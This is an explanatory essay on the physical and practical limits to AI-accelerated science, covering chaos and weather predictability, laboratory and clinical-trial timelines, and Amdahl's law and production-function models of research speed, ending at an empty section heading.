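Even an exact simulation on an unlimited computer has to start from measured values, and every measurement contains some error. In many systems this hardly matters. A clock that loses a second a day takes 60 days to fall a minute behind, and one that is ten times as accurate takes 600. But in a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, so a tenfold improvement in measurement may extend a useful forecast by only a few days. Better reasoning can't extend it further, because it can't supply the missing information about how the system started.

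### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecast of a chaotic system starts with a small error δ. After a time t the error is roughly δe^(λt), where λ is the growth rate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Forecast time grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time, about 2.3/λ, where λ is the exponential growth rate of errors. If errors double every day, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about 3.3 days, and a thousand times more precisely by about ten days.

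### Pinball

A simplified game of pinball shows where the exponential growth comes from. Three round bumpers of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. A tiny ball bounces among them without friction.

Suppose two launches follow paths a very small distance d apart. Because the bumper is curved, the balls hit it at points where its surface directions differ by at least d/R radians. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d for these bumpers. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

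The table gives the number of bounces before the error reaches 2 cm, which is large enough that a ball that should hit the middle of a bumper might miss it.

| Precision of the launch | About the size of | Bounces |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ m | The width of a hair | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁷ m | A virus | 7.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m | An atom | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁹ m | A billionth of an atom | 24.8 |

Going from the third row to the fourth makes the launch a billion times more precise and adds only ln(10⁹)/ln 5, or about 13, bounces. Gravitational-wave detectors can detect mirror movements as small as about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. Quantum uncertainty would probably prevent anyone from launching a light steel ball that precisely, and vibrations and air currents would interfere at far lower precision.

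### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested that forecasts would fail after about two weeks. Three years later Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that no improvement in measurement could extend forecasts far beyond a limit of this kind.

The horizon formula assumes a constant λ, which implies that better measurement always extends the horizon. But Lorenz argued that smaller errors in the atmosphere grow faster, because they affect small features, such as single clouds, that change quickly. Suppose an error takes 7 days to spread from storms to the whole globe, 3.5 days to reach storms from the next smaller scale, 1.75 days to reach that scale from the one below it, and so on. The total never exceeds 14 days, however small the first error is. Many meteorologists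 reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger claim that shrinking the error cannot extend the horizon past a fixed limit.

Physics-based simulations support the idea of a finite limit on weather prediction. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran a conventional weather model from starting states that differed by smaller and smaller amounts, down to a thousandth of today's uncertainty. The forecast horizon at first lengthened steadily, as the formula predicts, but then levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

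By the late 2010s, useful forecasts of mid-latitude weather reached about ten days ahead, up from seven 30 years earlier. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated that cutting the initial error to a tenth would extend this by up to five days, which corresponds to errors doubling about every day and a half. One of their test cases was a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016, which the standard forecast missed 15 days ahead. When they changed that forecast's starting state by about a tenth of the usual uncertainty, the new forecast showed extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures turned out normal or slightly warm.

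The exact limit is disputed. According to *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the study's methods and experiments. Falko Judt of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research put the limit for day-to-day weather at two to three weeks (Hosansky, *Confronting the unpredictable*, 2019). All these estimates depend on models, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from nearly the same state.

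### What AI weather models have achieved

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures for forecasts of up to two weeks. Once trained, the AI models can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. An earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records, so existing data proved far more useful than some experts had thought.

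Several studies have found that AI weather models struggle with unprecedented extremes. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year. Some runs became unstable, some drifted and some lost the seasonal cycle.

### Whether AI extends the limit

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) argued that the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer than two weeks. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to forecast past weather. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until the forecast matched the following two weeks as closely as possible. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases they fitted 32 days instead, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large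 as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. There therefore seems to be a starting state that leads to a good month-long forecast, but nobody knows how to find it without knowing what the weather did afterward.

The adjusted starting states reduced four-day error by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so some of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, nearly as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87%. Because such different adjustments all fit the known weather well, a good fit is weak evidence that any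 of them is right. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on prediction, because some of it may be due to overfitting.

Selz and Craig tested whether six AI models reproduce the growth of small errors, and none did so in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if better measurement could extend forecasts forever. Others showed a limit, but it came from numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared on a different type of processor. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of the smallest errors well.

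Vonich and Hakim suggested in 2025 that AI models might lack this early growth because it matters less in the real atmosphere than physicists think. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a different explanation in the training data, which leave out small, fast features. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a simplified mathematical system with slow large-scale variables and fast small-scale ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data had rapid error growth much like the system's own, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

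Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. (The one-hour version also has to run 24 times as often, which gives its own errors more chances to build up.)

An AI model can apparently learn the average effect of small-scale weather without its errors. That makes it good for forecasting but poor for estimating how long the real atmosphere is predictable. None of these studies demonstrates a useful forecast, made in advance, of a particular day's weather a month ahead.

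### The argument for a ceiling on intelligence

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could predict the future with certainty. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue that no real intelligence could come close to this. Instruments have finite precision, theories are reliable only where people have tested them, and heat and quantum effects add randomness. In chaotic systems, these small uncertainties grow large. On some tasks, this puts a low limit on how well even a machine with unlimited computing power could perform. Heninger and Johnson add that intelligence is much less useful without better predictions to plan with.

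They suspect this applies to people as well. Single neurons and small networks of them behave chaotically in some circumstances, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole does. If it does, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict some important human choices, which would make people harder to manipulate.

### Averages, steering and correction

Chaos often leaves averages predictable, as Heninger and Johnson acknowledge. We can't calculate where a pinball will be after 30 bounces, but we can launch it 10,000 times and count how often it leaves through each gap. Some of the newest long-range weather models take advantage of this. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Five to six weeks ahead, it outperformed the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts,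 on several measures. Another model, described in *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), was trained on more than 10,000 years of AI-generated weather and roughly matched the same centre's long-range forecasts. Such a forecast might show that a fortnight will probably be warmer than usual, but not which day it will rain.

Heninger and Johnson point out two exceptions. The statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably over time. Other systems can settle into one of several patterns, depending on how they start, so someone might know the averages for each pattern without knowing which one to expect.

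People can also avoid the chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp, which keeps it away from the bumpers. Similarly, a city can build flood defences that withstand any likely storm without knowing when the next one will come.

Frequent correction can replace a long forecast. Suppose a machine could measure the pinball's path to within 0.1 mm before every bounce and nudge the ball just as precisely. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bumper, where the machine would correct it. The machine could keep the ball among the bumpers indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead. It would need at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce to offset the fivefold growth in error. Fusion researchers similarly hold an unstable plasma in place by adjusting magnetic fields thousands of times a second.

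Sensitivity to small changes can even make a system easier to steer. In the early 1980s, NASA redirected a spacecraft called ISEE-3 towards a comet using little fuel, because the gravity of the Earth and Moon magnified the effect of small engine burns.

These replies leave the limit on forecasting in place, but they greatly weaken the argument that poor forecasts make plans ineffective. They are strongest when someone can measure a system quickly and influence it reliably, which nobody can yet do with a hurricane. Even testing a method for steering hurricanes would be difficult, because nobody knows exactly where a particular storm would have gone without the intervention.

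### Which scientific aims are affected

Chaos rules out long-range predictions of particular events, such as whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year. It also limits how far back scientists can calculate. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in the calculated positions of the inner planets grow roughly tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. To work out where the Earth was in its orbit on a date 150 million years ago, scientists would need to know its present position to within 0.15 millimetres, and the pull of every other relevant body just as accurately.

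Most of the aims discussed so far don't require predictions like these. Chaos doesn't prevent anyone from proving a theorem or discovering a law of nature. The atoms in a liquid move chaotically, so a simulation can't predict their individual paths for more than a tiny fraction of a second, but it can still estimate the liquid's density well. The team searching for a battery material needs to know how well it conducts lithium ions on average, not the path of any one ion. Medical researchers can likewise measure how often a drug works without predicting every patient's response.

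## How long physical experiments take

The duration of a physical experiment has five parts: queueing, preparation, the process under study, measurement and repetition. The table gives an example of each.

| Part | Materials laboratory | Drug trial | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing | Waiting for a free furnace | Waiting for approval and for patients to enrol | More equipment, simpler rules |
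| Preparation | Weighing and mixing powders | Making the doses and training the clinics | Robots |
| Process | The powders react | The disease runs its course | Sometimes a faster process |
| Measurement | An X-ray scan | A blood test | Faster instruments |
| Repetition | Trying another recipe | Treating more patients, or running another trial | Parallel runs, better choice of experiments |

The process being studied is usually the hardest part of an experiment to speed up. Many human cells take about a day to divide in a dish, and a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years. NASA's Kepler team wanted to see a planet pass in front of its star three times before accepting it, which takes at least two years for a planet with a one-year orbit.

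Some processes can be sped up more than one might expect. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) cites a materials platform that cut the time needed to fuse powders by heat from 2–6 hours to ten minutes, though nobody has found a comparable way to speed up the growth of a mouse.

### A materials synthesis, step by step

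In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. One of the best known is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders. Its software picks ingredients by analogy with published recipes, and robots mix and heat them, then identify the product with X-rays. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, an algorithm proposes another recipe.

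Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe the timing. For a recipe that calls for 900 °C, the main steps would take this long:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Mixing the powders | 9 minutes |
| Heating slowly to 300 °C | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Heating faster to 900 °C | 40 minutes |
| Holding at 900 °C | 4 hours |
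| Final cooling outside the furnace | 10 minutes |
| X-ray scan | 8 minutes |

The sample spends about seven of these seven and a half hours in the furnace, and drying and cooling take more time. Instant mixing and scanning would save only 17 minutes. The A-Lab is fast because it runs day and night with four furnaces, each holding up to eight samples. In 17 days it tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and made 36 of 57 target compounds.

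Choosing recipes well also reduced the number of experiments. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds. The software also recorded which pairs of substances reacted, so it could skip recipes that would lead to a mixture it had already seen. This ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes. But 11 of the 17 clear failures involved slow reactions. The team made two of those compounds after regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to a higher temperature.

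The paper originally claimed 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Outside researchers questioned whether the X-ray data identified all of them and whether they were new. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* that "novel" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake. They checked the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding the evidence for four inconclusive. The correction came about two years after the paper, so settling what the robots had made took far longer than the synthesis.

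According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But it still stops when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, and if this happens at night, a graduate student may have to fix the problem remotely.

### Six rounds of protein mixtures

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 directed a robotic laboratory in Boston. They aimed to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a broth of cell contents instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of small test mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system tested 36,000 mixtures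 in six months. The best one made a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record.

The mixtures usually reacted for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. If the plates in each round had run side by side, the reactions in all six rounds would have taken about five days, or 3% of the six months. People spent some of the remaining time adjusting chemical stocks, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed and preparing the cell broth. The last three rounds took only two months, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). A laboratory with enough machines and no delays between rounds might do all six in about a week.

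It's unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell broth. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Costs then fell sharply, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The team also didn't run a conventional optimisation program for comparison. The mixtures may suit some proteins better than others. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine of them.

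### How many experiments software can save

A self-driving laboratory can save time by running experiments faster or by needing fewer of them. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the reduction in the number of experiments in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*. They divided the number of experiments a reference method needed to reach a given result by the number the lab's software needed. The median ratio was 6, and it tended to be higher when the software had more variables to adjust.

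That probably overstates the advantage over a good scientist, because the most common reference method was choosing experiments at random. Most comparisons also replayed old data instead of running new experiments, and only 40% of the 111 studies reported any comparison.

Choosing experiments in rounds also adds time, because each round must wait for the results of the one before. Suppose an experiment takes a day, and a laboratory could either run 600 random experiments or have software choose 100 in ten rounds of ten. If the laboratory can run ten experiments a day, the random experiments take 60 days and the chosen ones take ten. If it can run 600 a day, the random experiments take one day, but the chosen ones still take ten. Software therefore saves the most time when equipment is scarce. When equipment is plentiful, software mainly saves materials, and larger rounds would make more sense.

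Large automated laboratories already exist. Scientific American reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, though the benefit of such laboratories to most drug makers remains unproven. Andrew Beam of the start-up Lila Sciences thinks most Nobel-worthy discoveries depend more on intelligence than on the number of experiments. If he is right, better reasoning could speed up discovery without much faster laboratories. But a robot can measure only what its instruments detect, so testing some ideas would first require a new instrument.

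### How many patients a trial needs

A drug trial needs enough people to distinguish the drug's effect from chance. Suppose it compares two groups of n people each, results within each group have a standard deviation of σ, and the drug changes the average by δ. The difference between the two groups' averages then has a random error of about σ√(2/n).

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. To achieve both, δ has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the random error. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

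n ≈ 16σ²/δ² people per group.

If blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial needs 64 people per group to detect the effect of a drug that lowers it by 5 points, and 1,600 per group if the drug lowers it by 1 point. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect half as large takes four times as many people, regardless of who designs the trial.

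A better designer can still change σ and δ. Choosing patients who are likely to respond increases δ, and measuring more precisely reduces σ. If patients' blood pressure before treatment has a correlation of 0.7 with the later reading, adjusting for it halves the number of people needed. In the Ginkgo experiment, repeats of the same protein mixture at first varied by more than 40%. Better stock solutions reduced this to a median of 17%, which by the formula cuts the number of repeats needed by a factor of more than five.

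Many trials count events, such as heart attacks. A similar formula shows that a trial of a drug that cuts the rate of heart attacks by a fifth must record about 630 of them. If 2% of participants have one each year, researchers could reach that number by following 6,300 people for five years or 31,500 for one.

This works even for some research on ageing. About 1% of 60-year-olds die each year, so a five-year trial of a treatment that quickly cut their death rate by a fifth would need roughly 12,600 volunteers. But if a treatment takes 30 years to work, a five-year trial can't show its benefits, however many people volunteer.

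More volunteers might be hard to find. Tomašev and colleagues warn that as AI designs drugs for narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from. New drugs also have to improve on better existing ones, so the differences that trials have to detect may shrink, and smaller differences take more participants to detect. If 2,000 people with a disease are willing to take part, they could fill 15 two-group trials that need 64 people per group, but they couldn't fill one that needs 1,600 per group.

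### Adaptive designs and early markers

In an adaptive trial, researchers change the plan as results come in, following rules set in advance. In the simplest version, they can stop early if the drug is clearly working. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false finding. Five checks at the usual 5% threshold would produce one about 14% of the time, so each check has to use a stricter threshold. With five well-planned checks, a trial of a drug that works as expected needs roughly a fifth fewer patients on average.

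Organisers can save more time by testing several drugs at once and cutting out delays. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments enrolled its first patient nine days after the organisers drafted the plan. Within about 100 days it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Commercial trials in the UK recently took 122 days just to set up, down from 169 a year earlier, according to Xtalks' *World Clinical Trials Day 2026* (2026). But RECOVERY tested existing drugs in hospitals full of patients, and it counted deaths within 28 days. A trial in a slow disease could start as quickly but would take longer to produce a result.

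An early marker is a measurement that changes long before the outcome people care about. HIV drugs reduce the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, so trials no longer have to wait for patients to develop AIDS. But relying on a bad marker can be dangerous. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. In a trial that eventually tested this, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

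Early markers, like accelerated battery tests, have to be checked against real outcomes, which means following patients until those outcomes occur. An AI that understood the disease well might find better markers, and every later trial of a similar drug could use them. A drug that works in a different way might need another long trial.

### From the first volunteer to approval

The US Food and Drug Administration describes typical drug trials as follows:

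| Phase | Main purpose | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a safe dose | 20 to 100 | Several months |
| 2 | Look for benefits and side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years |
| 3 | Confirm that the drug works and monitor its safety | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years |

These lengths add up to less than seven years, but IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports that clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025. It attributes this to slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between them. The time spent enrolling patients and waiting between trials doesn't depend on biology, so better organisation could save some of it.

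Drug companies have so far struggled to shorten clinical trials. The median phase 3 trial grew from 35.7 months in 2005–07 to 42.9 months in 2012–14, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cycle Time Reduction Remains Elusive* (2015). Failures add more time. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counts 1,002 industry trials that ended early in 2025, compared with 4,364 that finished or reached their main goal.

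AI has shortened the work before trials much more than the trials themselves. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease. The company says it had a candidate ready for preclinical testing after 18 months, compared with the usual five or six years. The first evidence of benefit in patients took nearly four more years. In that 12-week trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml in the 17 on a placebo. Groups this small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the drug still needs a larger trial.

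Other AI-designed drugs have had mixed results. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 drugs discovered with AI that had completed phase 1 trials, of which 21 had succeeded, a higher rate than usual. Only four of ten had succeeded in phase 2, where most drugs first have to show that they work. That is about the usual rate, though ten drugs are too few to establish much. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with physics simulations and machine learning, succeeded in phase 3 trials at the end of 2025.

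If AI-designed drugs failed less often, companies would run fewer useless trials, which might save more time than making each trial shorter. The phase 2 results don't yet show a lower failure rate, but most of the drugs tested came from much weaker AI than the systems considered here.

### Waiting for instruments and orbits

In particle physics and astronomy, building the instrument can take longer than using it. The European laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the collider began its main research programme in March 2010. Finding the Higgs boson took only about two more years. Such machines are also expensive to run, and Tomašev and colleagues expect AI scientists to compete for time on them.

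NASA began planning the James Webb Space Telescope in the mid-1990s and launched it in December 2021. The telescope took about a month to reach its orbit around the Sun, and NASA released its first full-colour images about six months after launch. Most of the 25 years before launch were spent on design, manufacturing, testing and waiting for money. Better engineers and robots could speed up much of that work.

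Travel time is harder to reduce. The Cassini spacecraft launched in 1997 and took almost seven years to reach Saturn. A more powerful rocket could shorten the trip, but someone would have to build and test it first.

### An estimate for biomedical research

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI could speed up a whole biomedical project. They searched studies published up to March 2025 and found 20 measured speed-ups in 16 publications. Most of these speed-ups were either below threefold or far higher. From them, they estimated that current AI could make research about twice as fast. For future AI that needs little or no supervision, they assumed that cognitive work would go 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast.

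They applied these figures to an imaginary three-year project in which three months of laboratory time depended on biology and couldn't be shortened.

| Kind of work | Now | With future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 24 months | 24 ÷ 100 = 0.24 months |
| Physical, compressible | 9 months | 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 months |
| Physical, fixed by biology | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 36 months | 3.6 months |

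The project becomes ten times as fast, and biological processes take up 83% of the remaining time. This result depends heavily on the assumption that biology fixes three of the twelve months of laboratory work. If it fixed nine, the project would take 9.4 months, and the speed-up would be less than fourfold.

The figure of 25 for physical work is also doubtful, because some published speed-ups come from running experiments in parallel. In one study, a robot performed 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. A person would have needed about half a day for each, so the robot was about 40 times as fast overall. But it handled 16 samples at a time and worked through the night, and no single experiment ran 40 times as fast. In a project where each experiment depends on the last, the gain would be much smaller. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge this difference between speed and throughput.

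They then asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge the estimates against projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. Seven of the eight thought 25 was too high for carrying out experiments. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time. All seven who rated experiment design, a cognitive task, thought 100 was too high.

The researchers also rated twelve possible limits on the speed-up. How quickly the scientific community could absorb the new tools was the only limit that all eight considered at least moderate. Two called it moderate, four major and two crucial. Most thought the need for people to set the direction of research was a minor or insignificant limit.

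Eight people are too few for a precise ranking, and none of them had worked with AI as capable as the survey described. Slow adoption by human scientists might also matter less if AI did most of the research.

Administrative queues could still slow such machines down. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite averages of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review. Institutions could remove most of this waiting by changing their procedures, without any advance in biology.

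### How far the Human Genome Project generalises

Optimists often cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent. It began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished in 2003, only two years early, but the work became much faster along the way. Researchers spent much of the 1990s making maps and improving their methods. With new automated machines, they then produced most of a draft sequence between early 1999 and June 2000.

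They could do this because sequencing is easy to divide. Laboratories cut the DNA into short fragments, read them on many machines at once and used computers to reassemble the sequence. No reading depended on another's result, each took only hours, and overlapping fragments helped reveal mistakes. The laboratories also knew roughly how many letters there were to read.

Sequencing kept getting cheaper after the project ended, and the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later. By contrast, Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubled every nine years. Drug companies had cheap sequencing and ever faster computers for much of this time, but they still had to recruit patients and follow them through their illnesses.

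The precedent therefore applies best to large surveys that researchers can split into short, independent measurements, such as mapping the connections in a brain or measuring what each gene does in cultured cells. It applies poorly to long trials and to research in which each experiment depends on the previous one.

Even in sequencing, some of the work had to wait for new instruments. The 2003 sequence of the human genome left out about 8% of it, mostly repetitive stretches that no one could piece together with the machines of the time. Researchers published the missing parts in 2022, after new machines could read much longer fragments.

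## How the pace of research is set when reasoning is cheap

A project that spends most of its time on experiments gains little from faster thinking, and a formula from computer design shows how little. In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to research. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on reasoning, and suppose the reasoning becomes s times as fast. The other work still takes 1 − p of the original time, while the reasoning takes only p/s. The speed-up of the whole project is therefore

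S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Amdahl's law limits how much a research project gains from faster reasoning. If reasoning takes 80% of the project's time, making it ten times as fast makes the project about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast reasoning would make the project only five times as fast, because the other 20% of the time would remain.

| Share of time spent on reasoning | Reasoning 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
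|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to whole fields. He guesses that AI could take over about 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. His guess for commercial aviation is 30%, which would allow a speed-up of about 1.4 times, because manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace expensive fleets.

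Errors in these guesses matter much more for mathematics than for aviation. If the true share in aviation were 40%, the limit would rise only from 1.4 to 1.7, but if the true share in mathematics were 99%, it would rise from 10 to 100.

The limit from Amdahl's law also depends on the rest of the project staying the same, and Duraisamy acknowledges that it might not. A better reasoner can often get the same answer from fewer experiments. If the project that is 80% reasoning needed only a third of its experiments, the time spent on them would fall from 20% of the original total to under 7%, and the maximum speedup would rise from 5 times to 15 times.

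### Letting reasoning replace experiments

Economists have a more flexible formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. Let L be the amount of reasoning, K the amount of experiments or compute, and Y the pace of research. The constant-elasticity production function is

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight on reasoning is α, a number between 0 and 1. If L and K both start at 1, a 1% increase in reasoning raises the pace by about α%. The number ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is above one, enough of either input can make up for a shortage of the other.

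If ρ is below zero and K stays the same, the pace has a ceiling. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the formula approaches

Y = (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × K.

Forethought's 2025 research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates this ceiling for several values of ρ, with α = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1. The table also gives the pace before it reaches the ceiling.

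| ρ | Elasticity σ | Pace with 100 times the reasoning | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 32 | None |

Amdahl's law is the first row of this table. With ρ = −1 and K = 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(α/L + (1 − α)), which is Amdahl's law with α in place of p and L in place of s. Values of ρ closer to zero describe research in which good thinking can make some experiments unnecessary.

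The ceiling is also very sensitive to α. With ρ = −0.2, it is about 3 if α is 0.2, 32 if α is 0.5, and more than 3,000 if α is 0.8. A single elasticity therefore couldn't describe all of science, even if measured perfectly.

None of these ceilings is permanent, because each rises in proportion to K. Doubling the number of laboratories doubles the ceiling, and AI could help design and build the new ones. But the formula leaves out serial time, so it gives how much research a field completes per year, not how soon the first results arrive.

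### A number that hardly anyone has measured

Whether cheap reasoning would make research twice as fast or a thousand times as fast depends largely on ρ. There are very few estimates of ρ for research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives one of the first, for research on AI. It covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when people still did nearly all the thinking and experiments ran on computers.

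Their method uses prices to estimate how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If replacement is easy, companies should have bought much more computing per employee. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when pay rises 1% relative to the price of computing.

The first model gives an elasticity of substitution between reasoning and compute of 2.58, so each easily replaces the other and the pace of research has no ceiling. The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though computing became cheaper per unit. This second model gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity,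 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra reasoning would add nothing without more experiments.

The data can't settle which model is right. They consist of 27 annual observations, and the staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the first model's elasticity fell to 0.89. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, so unlike the original estimate it implies a ceiling. With α = 0.5, that ceiling would be roughly 300.

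Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity estimates if the error were the same every year, but if the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

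Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would be cheap, but the answers would have to be implausibly precise. With α = 0.5, doubling the reasoning alone raises the pace by 33% if ρ is −1, 38% if it is −0.4, and 41% if it is zero. A manager could hardly tell these apart, yet in the first case more reasoning can at most double the pace, in the second it can raise it at most 5.7 times, and in the third there is no limit.

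### Reasons to doubt the low ceilings

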